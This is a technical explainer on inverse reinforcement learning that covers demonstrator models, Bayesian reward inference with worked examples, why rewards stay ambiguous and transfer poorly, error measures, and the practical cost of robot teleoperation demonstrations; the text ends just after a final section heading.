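# The limits of inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations

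## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of a person's behaviour to infer what the person is trying to achieve. The person might drive a car or guide a robot arm through a task. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that would explain those actions, meaning a rule that scores each step of behaviour. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward function and a computer finds the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

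People use IRL because reward functions are hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, room for pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and the inconvenience of changing lanes, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify these weights, even though they both knew how to drive. In their experience, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the robot's behaviour looks right. Demonstrating the task is often much easier. But inferring what someone wants from a demonstration requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and much of the trouble with IRL comes from that assumption.

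### The problem stated

IRL papers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (in driving, for example, where the car is, how fast it is moving, and where the other cars are) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. The reward function R assigns a number to each step.

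A policy is a rule saying which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The formulas below also use Q⋆(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

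The IRL problem is an MDP with the reward removed and demonstrations supplied instead. Demonstrations are trajectories that a person, the demonstrator, produces to show how the task is done. The learner is usually given the transition function and the discount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the learner's task as observing a policy that arose from an unknown reward and finding a reward as similar as possible to it. In practice the learner observes a limited number of trajectories rather than the whole policy, and even a whole policy typically fits many different rewards.

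### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations and does not require a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a table of states and correct actions and fits a policy to it. Parr (2024) describes cloning as simple but fragile in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University. The demonstrations cover few states, and the copy may fail when the surroundings change. For example, highway traffic differs on every trip, so repeating the demonstrator's movements would not count as driving.

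A reward can remain useful when the environment changes, because a computer can work out a new policy from it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes Ng and Russell's remark that a reward is also often "much more parsimonious" than a policy, meaning that it is a shorter description. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, suggests that a reward may also carry over to a different machine. A copied sequence of joint movements is useless to a robot with different joints, but the goal "get the cup to the table without spilling" still applies.

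An inferred reward can also be used to outperform the demonstrator. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) tested this with a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. From those flights they inferred a cost function (a reward with its sign flipped) and computed the best controller for it. Judged by the original cost, which the algorithm was not given, the new controller always did at least as well as the demonstrations and often did better, whereas copying the flights would have reproduced their errors. The result is encouraging, but these errors came from random noise that the researchers added, and a human pilot's errors may be different.

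Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL, which have different standards of success. When IRL is used for imitation, the inferred reward is a means to good behaviour, so it hardly matters whether the demonstrator really has those preferences. When the aim is to learn what a person wants, a reward that misrepresents those wants is a failure even if it reproduces every demonstration.

### Rewards as weighted sums

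The gap between the two uses shows up in one of the field's best-known algorithms. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a state such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane":

R(s) = w·Φ(s) = w₁Φ₁(s) + w₂Φ₂(s) + … + wₖΦₖ(s)

The designer supplies the features Φ, and only the weights w are unknown. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations.

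A learner can match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the true reward weights w. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two expected returns differ by at most ε for any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones. The algorithm repeatedly picks the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops once the margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features.

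"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that its method may not recover the right reward. Its proof requires only that the learned behavior match the demonstrator's feature totals. That is enough to build a car that drives like its owner, but not to determine how much the owner minds tailgating.

### Three models of the demonstrator

To learn the weights, an IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions. Most algorithms use one of three such models.

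Ng and Russell assumed optimality: in every state the person takes an action with the highest Q⋆. For a policy π this means

Q⋆(s, π(s)) ≥ Q⋆(s, a) for every state s and action a.

With finitely many states, these conditions are linear inequalities in R, and standard software can search for a solution. However, too many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. The model is also brittle, because if a driver takes one wrong turn, the inequalities exclude the driver's actual reward.

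Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes by making the person Boltzmann-rational. Better actions are likelier, but every action has some chance:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′.

The odds of choosing action a over action b in state s are exp(β × (Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b))). For a given β, the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two actions, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than those that lose little. β is how much confidence the learner has in the person's skill. At β = 0 the person is assumed to choose uniformly at random, and as β grows the modeled choices approach optimal ones.

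The third model uses the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probability distribution that agrees with the data and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to whole trajectories in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, the one with the highest entropy gives a trajectory ξ a probability proportional to exp(w·Φ(ξ)), where Φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory. This model resembles Boltzmann rationality but can give different probabilities when Boltzmann choices are made one action at a time. If three equally good roads lead to the same town and two of them share their first stretch, the trajectory model gives each road a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action splits the probability evenly at the first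 fork, so the separate road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

Ziebart and his co-authors tested the trajectory model on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. On trips held back from training, the model's predicted route overlapped with the driver's real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for the fastest route. So inferred rewards help to predict people, by a modest margin. The test provides little evidence about whether the weights are what the drivers care about, because it scored only routes.

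The 2008 derivation is exact only where actions have certain outcomes. For worlds with chance in them, the helicopter paper introduced maximum causal entropy. The person now behaves as if maximising

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H, the entropy, measures how evenly the person spreads their choices in a state, and α sets how much that spread counts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the word "causal". Entropy taken over whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the world, and so would favour gambles with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

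The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" value in the place of Q⋆:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α)

Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s′, a′) / α) ]

Q⋆ considers only the best next action, while Qsoft takes all of them into account, so a plan that leaves several good options open scores higher than one that depends on a single correct move. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures this preference.

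### From one demonstration to a belief about the reward

Once a behavioural model gives the probability of each action under each reward, Bayes' rule turns the calculation around. Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before any demonstration. It can be uniform, or it can favour rewards that are near zero in most states. For each candidate they compute the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward would have done what this person did, multiplying over the observed actions. Prior times likelihood, rescaled so that the total is 1, gives the posterior:

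P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The learner ends up with a probability distribution over rewards, which is useful because several rewards may fit the demonstrations. To choose its actions, it can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy minimises the expected loss.

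A small example shows the whole calculation. A person shows a robot how to carry coffee across an office. Path A takes 1 unit of time and spills 1 unit of coffee. Path B takes 2 units of time and spills nothing. The reward is

reward = −time − w × spill

which is a weighted sum of two features with one unknown weight. The robot's designers consider two values possible, w = 3 (spills matter a lot) and w = 0.5 (they hardly matter), at even odds, and they set β = 1. The person shows path B.

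| | If w = 3 | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the demonstration | 50% | 50% |
| Reward of path A | −4 | −1.5 |
| Reward of path B | −2 | −2 |
| Probability that the person shows B | 88% | 38% |
| Belief after seeing B | 70% | 30% |

The likelihood of 88% is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), and the likelihood of 38% is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−1.5)). Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.440 and 0.189, so the posterior probability of the first reward is 0.440 / (0.440 + 0.189), or 70%. When there is only one choice to make, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy (with α = 1) give the same numbers.

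The belief in w = 3 rises by only 20 points because path B is weak evidence. A person who hardly minds spills loses only half a unit by taking B, and so would take it 38% of the time. A second demonstration of B would raise the belief to 84%, while a single demonstration of A instead would have cut it to 16%. The confidence parameter matters as much as the data. With one demonstration of B, the belief is 93% at β = 5 and 53% at β = 0.1.

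The example also shows that a demonstration in one building can change the robot's choice in another where nobody has demonstrated anything. A copied policy would miss this. Suppose a second building has the same short path, but its dry path takes 3 units of time. Before the demonstration, the average weight is 1.75, so the short path scores −2.75 against −3 for the dry path, and the robot would take the short path and spill. Afterwards, the average weight is 2.25, so the short path scores −3.25 and the robot takes the dry path.

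### The assumptions inside the 70%

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on three assumptions about the person. First, dividing by exp(−2) + exp(−4) assumes that the person could have taken either path A or path B, and no other. If path A had been unavailable, the person would have taken B regardless of what they thought of spills, and the belief should have stayed at 50%.

The parameter β has to account for everything the person gets wrong. Under the Boltzmann formula, a mistake is more likely the less reward it loses, and is otherwise random. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person follows a fixed policy, which lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions. If mistakes are like this, their effect averages out over more demonstrations. But if a person misjudges the length of path B in the same way every morning, more demonstrations will not remove the error. The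 problem remains after two decades of work, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, still counts the shortcomings of demonstrators among the central concerns of IRL.

The last claim is easy to overlook because the same w is used both to explain the person's choice and to score the robot's. Using one w for both is right only if the person acts as they want the robot to act. Someone might take the long path to stretch their legs, or to show the robot where the cups are, and not care about the carpet. The belief in w = 3 would still rise to 70%, because the calculation would be the same.

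## Why even perfect demonstrations leave the reward uncertain

Suppose the learner's assumptions about the person are all correct and it has unlimited demonstrations, so it can learn the whole policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. The reward can still be uncertain. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), several rewards often fit even infinite data equally well. This problem, called reward ambiguity, exists even without unknown errors by the demonstrator, though such errors make it worse.

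Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward uncertain because the reward has more unknown numbers than the policy can determine. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), the reward depends on the state and the action, so n states and k actions give n × k unknowns. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The paper proves that, for a demonstrator who follows the entropy model, these free numbers are the values of the states, meaning the return the demonstrator expects from each state onwards. The learner can choose any values, and exactly one reward will fit both those values and the observed policy. For example, if someone walks to a café every morning and then on to a park, the policy alone doesn't show whether they like the café or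 the park.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The simplest ambiguity is that a constant reward explains any behavior under the optimality model. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no series of experiments can rule it out. This problem is specific to the optimality model. Under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, a person with a constant reward would choose at random, so any clear preference rules out a constant reward. However, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted behavior unchanged under all three models.

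Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. The scale of the rewards therefore can't be inferred from an optimal demonstrator's choices. It can be inferred from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator if the learner knows β, because larger rewards make the person's choices more consistent. If β is unknown, the scale is uncertain again, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour.

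Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a doorway has potential 10, every other state has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Stepping into the doorway now adds 9 to the reward. Stepping out subtracts 10, but one step later, so the loss is discounted to 9 and the two changes cancel. Over an endless trajectory, all the added rewards and losses cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so can't be changed by any policy.

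The last ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. A person choosing an action cares about its expected reward, so if the action leads to each of two rooms half the time, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two rooms have the same effect as 1 and 1. Shifting reward between outcomes this way is called redistribution over next states. A transition that never occurs can have any reward, since it adds nothing to the expectation.

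This uncertainty does not matter as long as the robot works in the environment where the person demonstrated. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. If their parameters are known, the Boltzmann and entropy models determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. A learner that uses the correct one of these two models will therefore recover a reward that ranks policies in that environment as the true reward does.

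If we assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally, demonstrations identify the best actions but usually not how the others rank. A driver who always takes the motorway doesn't show whether the back road is slightly slower or flooded, and the difference matters when a robot can't quite carry out the best policy. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than a flawless one, provided that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, because their frequency reveals how much reward each one loses.

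### How the reward fails in a new environment

Ambiguities that are harmless in one environment can become harmful when the robot moves to another. For example, a building might be laid out so that turning left always leads to room L and turning right always leads to room M. The person's true reward is 1 for reaching L and 0 for reaching M, whichever way they turn. Nobody who turns right in this building reaches L, so IRL may assign a reward of 5 to turning right and reaching L, when the true reward is 1, and still explain every demonstration perfectly.

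In a second building, the robot reaches L 90% of the time if it turns left and 50% of the time if it turns right. Otherwise it ends up in M.

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| First building, true value | 1 | 0 |
| First building, learned value | 1 | 0 |
| Second building, true value | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second building, learned value | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The robot turns right, because 50% of 5 is 2.5, and collects 0.5 on average when it could have had 0.9.

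A designer could prevent this by assuming that the reward depends only on the room reached. Both ways of reaching L would then have to give the same reward. But this works only if the assumption is true of the person, who may also care how they got there.

Skalse and Abate give an example in which the uncertainty comes from the rewards of transitions that do occur. On a slippery grid, a robot that tries to step right moves right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function could assign 1 to each of those three moves. Another could assign −1 to the straight move and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, and if moves to the left have the opposite signs, the two functions give every action the same expected reward. On a dry grid, where each step goes where the robot intends, the robot would go right under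 the first function and left under the second.

Changing the discount causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot can go straight to its goal or stop at a halfway point first. Shaping with γ = 0.9 can add 90 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it, with no net effect. At γ = 0.99, the same adjustments make the stop look 9 points worse than it is. Larger potentials can make the error arbitrarily large.

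Skalse and Abate prove general versions of these examples. If the transition function changes even slightly in a single state, the rewards that explain the original behaviour include some that differ as much as two rewards can in the behaviour they favour in the new environment. The same holds for any change of discount, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and an algorithm that favours simple rewards may have little reason to choose such rewards. The theorems rule out a guarantee that the learned reward will transfer, but experiments are needed to find out how often transfer fails in practice.

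### Observing the person in several environments

One environment is occasionally enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which each action has only one possible outcome and the demonstrator follows the entropy model. A deadline makes potential shaping detectable, because the potential of the final state no longer shrinks to zero and so affects the person's choices. The paper gives conditions under which such behaviour determines the reward of every state and action up to a constant. In a simple case from Cao and colleagues, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough if the person can stay put at the start and can reach every state within d steps.

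When outcomes are random, even perfect demonstrations may not reveal the reward. If the next state is chosen at random whatever the person does, one state could be worth 10 more than the others without affecting the person's behaviour. Kim and colleagues use this example to show that their result for deterministic outcomes does not carry over to random ones.

The more general solution is to change the environment and observe the person again. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. The path is consistent with only x being rewarding, or with a square y along the way being rewarding too. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the person goes to y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away, then y is rewarding, and the learner also gets a bound on y's reward relative to x's.

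An experimenter who can create any transition function needs very few environments to estimate the reward. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states through knockout rounds in which the person chooses between two states, with many pairs tested at once. It then offers the person a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones. Adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments would be enough. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic.

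They therefore also tested a learner that could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5 points, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing a demonstrator who follows the entropy model in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ enough. Each policy leaves one unknown value per state, but both policies must come from the same reward, which links the two sets of unknowns. Two different discounts in the same environment can also work. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) examines this case alongside observations of two and three experts.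 This seems hard to use with one person, who can't adopt a new discount on request.

The proof has two limits. Cao and colleagues warn that when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the reward. Their reward also doesn't depend on which state follows an action. If a person cares how they arrive in a room, the designer would have to include the manner of arrival in the description of the state.

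With a physical robot, each new environment requires new demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) observes that a laboratory can easily change an object's position, mass or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The paper's algorithm is designed to need fewer demonstrations by choosing the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward.

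The researchers compared three ways of choosing environments for demonstrations, using small simulated tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded the most reward it lost in any of them. When the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, learning from one environment lost 0.18, while rotating through all ten and choosing actively each lost 0.03, so most of the improvement came from variety. When some were near-duplicates and others unusual, choosing actively lost 0.13, compared with 0.20 for rotating and 0.24 for learning from one environment.

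In a further test with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward, but a person might stop instead. All the demonstrations came from a computer that followed the assumed behavioural model, so it is unknown how many fewer demonstrations active choice would need from human operators.

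More demonstrations can't make up for a poor set of environments. Villin and colleagues prove that additional demonstrations reduce only part of the error. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. This constrains a laboratory that can add weight to a cup but can't rebuild the arm. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) still describe reward transfer as unreliable for new combinations of goals and dynamics. They train one neural network to represent the goal and another to represent the dynamics, and report better transfer than earlier methods in simulation, using some data from the new setting.

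### Measuring the error of a recovered reward

Researchers who know the true reward, as they do in simulations, can measure how far the recovered reward is from it in several ways. The most direct is parameter distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards' parameters. This measure can be badly misleading, because multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same room are almost identical but lead to opposite behaviour. Villin and colleagues remove one such problem by ignoring constant shifts before they measure the distance.

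Log loss is an alternative when the learner reports probabilities. It is −log of the probability the learner gives to the true reward, so it is zero when the learner is certain of the true reward and very large when it is confident in a wrong one. In the coffee example, if w = 3 is correct, the demonstration of path B lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.36.

Ambiguity limits how low this measure can go. Suppose the learner in the first building assigns equal probability to a reward of 1 and a reward of 5 for reaching L by a right turn. No number of demonstrations there will bring the loss below 0.69, though the uncertainty is harmless as long as the robot stays in that building. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 turned left once in the second building, the probability of the true reward would rise to 78% and the loss would fall to 0.25.

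Regret measures consequences. It is the true reward lost by following a given policy in place of the best one:

regret = max J(π) − J(π_learned)

where J is the expected return under the true reward. Regret is often what a robot's owner cares about, but zero regret in one environment is no evidence of a correct reward. That is why Villin and colleagues look for the worst case over many environments.

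STARC distances, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, compare the rewards themselves but ignore the differences that have no effect on how policies rank. Skalse and Abate compute them in three steps. The first removes shaping and redistribution, for example by replacing each reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy and the average runs over the possible next states S′. Averaging removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the V terms cancel it. The second step divides the result by its length, which removes scale. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards and halves it:

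d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance bounds worst-case regret, measured relative to the range of possible returns, from above and below, up to constant factors. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

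In the second building, the true values are 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting their average leaves 0.2 and −0.2. The learned values, 0.9 and 2.5, become −0.8 and 0.8. After scaling, the two pairs point in exactly opposite directions, so the distance between them is 1.

| Error of the learned reward | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | 4 | 4 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.4 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 |

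The learned reward is the same in both columns. A STARC distance, like regret, therefore depends on the environment as well as the reward, so researchers who report one have to specify the environment. All these measures also require the true reward, which nobody can observe directly in a real person.

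## Why demonstrations on complex robots are hard and costly to give

Observing a person in several environments can reduce uncertainty about the reward, but someone has to give all those demonstrations. Driving demonstrations are easy to collect because people drive anyway and a GPS logger can record them. To demonstrate a task on a robot arm, someone has to move the arm, usually by teleoperation, which means controlling it from a distance through a device such as a joystick or a headset. This tends to get harder as the robot gets more joints, and some tasks are almost impossible to demonstrate this way.

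### What the operator has to control

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, roughly one for each joint. Putting a gripper at a given point and angle takes six of them, three for position and three for rotation. Many arms have a seventh joint, which lets the elbow swing while the gripper stays still. Hands with fingers add many more. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses two robots that each have two seven-joint arms. Including their hands, one has 26 degrees of freedom and the other has 54.

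Most control devices have far fewer axes than a complex robot has movements to control. A joystick with two axes can cover the six movements of a gripper only if the operator switches between three modes, for example one for moving across the table, one for height and turning, and one for tilting. Reaching down diagonally while turning the wrist then becomes a series of separate moves. A second arm doubles the work. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) argues that one person cannot reliably steer several robots at once through a complex task. Existing systems either have the operator switch between robots while the others wait, or give each robot its own operator. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used two people, one for each arm, for a simulated task in which two arms pass a hammer between them.

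With some devices, the operator directs only the gripper, and software calculates the joint angles that put it where the operator wants it. This calculation is called inverse kinematics, and it has no solution if the target is out of reach. Near certain postures, called singularities, such as an arm stretched out straight, a small movement of the gripper requires very large movements of the joints. An operator watching the gripper may not notice that the arm is approaching one.

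Fingers raise another problem, because a robot's hand rarely has the proportions of a person's. Software has to translate one into the other, which roboticists call retargeting. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *ImMimic*, do this for recorded human motion by choosing, at every moment, the joint angles q that minimise

Σ ‖ c·pᵢ − fᵢ(q) ‖² + λ ‖ q − q_previous ‖²

Here pᵢ is the position of the i-th point on the person's hand, fᵢ(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot's hand, and c adjusts for size. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes sudden jumps. For live control they match the directions of the finger segments instead of the positions. With either method, the best match can still be poor. One of their robot hands has a short thumb, so its index finger hit the hammer it was meant to pick up. Another was too large to hold a spatula firmly.

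Even if the robot's hand matched the operator's perfectly, the operator would still lack a sense of touch. *ExoStart* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, included a small test that separates this problem from the mismatch between hands. The researchers built an exoskeleton, a rigid glove whose joints correspond one to one with those of a three-fingered robot hand. An operator wore it both to handle real objects directly and to steer a simulated robot hand. Because the glove was the same in both cases, a mismatch between hands can't explain the difference.

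| Task | Handling the object directly | Steering the simulated hand |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 10 of 10, in 8 seconds | 9 of 10, in 48 seconds |
| Unscrew a nut | 10 of 10, in 15 seconds | 4 of 10, in 393 seconds |
| Flip a cube in the hand | 10 of 10, in 10 seconds | 0 of 10 |

The times are averages over successful attempts, and attempts were limited to 10 minutes. Si and colleagues attribute the gap to the forces the operator feels when touching the object. Teleoperation also adds delay and often gives a worse view, and the test doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Simulated contact may have made the task harder too. But the pattern across tasks fits their explanation. The operator got around the peg problem by putting the peg down and picking it up again, which requires little sense of touch, but there is no similar way around turning a cube between the fingers.

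### How the control devices compare

A leader arm is a small arm with its joints in the same order as the robot's. The operator moves it by hand and the robot's joints copy it, so no inverse kinematics is needed. *U-ARM* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a design with about $50 of parts and lists the competitors' prices used in the table below.

| Device | What the operator controls | Price | Main weakness |
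|---|---|---|---|
| Game controller | Position and rotation of the gripper | $20 | Difficult for fine work |
| SpaceMouse, a knob to push and twist | Position and rotation of the gripper | $220 | Hard to use with two arms |
| Virtual reality headset | A gripper or hand that follows the operator's own | $500 | Can cause motion sickness |
| Leader arm | Every joint of one arm | $50 to $270 | No control of separate fingers |
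| Cameras that track the bare hand | Arm and fingers | $1,700 | Loses sight of hidden fingers |
| ALOHA, leader arms with matching robot arms | Every joint of two arms | At least $24,000 | Price |
| Guiding the robot by hand | The joints themselves | Nothing beyond the robot | Too many joints to hold at once |
| Exoskeleton glove | Every finger joint | 3D-printed parts and sensors | A new glove for each robot hand |

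Zou and colleagues give two cost figures for ALOHA, $24,000 and more than $50,000. Guiding the robot by hand, called kinesthetic teaching, lets the person feel resistance through the robot and works well for an arm with a simple gripper. Si and colleagues note that one team has extended it to a many-fingered hand, but only while the arm stayed still.

A cheap device can be good enough for some tasks and poor for others. Zou and colleagues compared their leader arm with a $20 game controller on five real tasks, such as moving a bottle from a shelf to a basket. The leader arm was faster, averaging 17.7 seconds against the controller's 29.0, because people find it natural to sweep an arm across a table. But it succeeded less often, 75.8% of the time against 83.0%. The gap was largest for stacking one can on another, where the leader arm succeeded 39.6% of the time and the controller 64.0%. An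 operator can stop the robot at once by letting go of a joystick, whereas a leader arm transmits every hand tremor to the robot.

The cost of collecting demonstrations depends on the time per successful one. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each success takes about 23 seconds with the leader arm and about 35 with the controller. For stacking cans, each success takes 53 seconds with the leader arm and 49 with the controller, so the leader arm loses its advantage when the task is delicate.

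The devices' trajectories also differed in shape, with the controller producing straight segments along one axis at a time and the leader arm producing smooth curves. An IRL algorithm that doesn't account for the device could interpret the corners between segments as something the person wanted.

### What a demonstration costs

Lee and colleagues compared the working time needed to collect demonstrations in their own laboratory. Teleoperating a robot took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. One person filming their own hands produced 45 minutes per hour. People also work faster with their own hands, so the gap in finished demonstrations was wider, with 38 per person-hour for teleoperation and 214 for video.

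Tasks vary widely around such averages. Liu and colleagues recorded how often teleoperated attempts succeeded with four devices mounted on the same robot arm: two two-fingered grippers, a four-fingered hand and a five-fingered hand.

| | Pick and place | Push | Hammer | Flip with a spatula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own hand | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Robotiq gripper | 82% | 88% | 48% | 28% |
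| Fin Ray gripper | 83% | 88% | 52% | 46% |
| Allegro hand (four fingers) | 70% | 86% | 4% | 32% |
| Ability hand (five fingers) | 68% | 91% | 22% | 45% |

More fingers made some tasks harder but not others. Pushing a cube was about as easy with any number of fingers, and a two-fingered gripper gave the worst result with the spatula. Hammering did get harder, because the operator had to get the wrist angle exactly right while the fingers held a heavy tool. Operators recorded 0.12 successful hammer demonstrations per minute with the Allegro hand, compared with 2.8 using their own hands. At those rates, a hundred demonstrations would take about 14 hours with the Allegro hand and 36 minutes without it.

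When a laboratory discards failed demonstrations, a Boltzmann model cannot learn from the mistakes in them. If only 4% of attempts are kept, the recordings make the operator look far more reliable than they were, and the learner may set the confidence parameter β too high.

Labour is still a cost when the hardware is cheap. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built for under $300, including a small robot arm, a game controller and two cameras. Teleoperating the arm to stack blocks produced 20 demonstrations in 40 minutes. Filming a person stacking them produced 100 in 15 minutes, about 13 times as fast.

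Better interfaces narrow the gap. In *TeleDex*, Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026) strapped a phone to the operator's wrist so that its camera could follow the fingers. After two minutes of practice, all seven people new to the system completed all three tasks with a many-fingered robot hand. Moving three objects across a table and back took them 74 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for a person working by hand at a pace suitable for teaching. Pressing marked piano keys took 76 seconds, compared with 21. None of these tasks involved turning an object within the hand, the task at which Si's operator failed completely.

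### How the operator's skill changes the data

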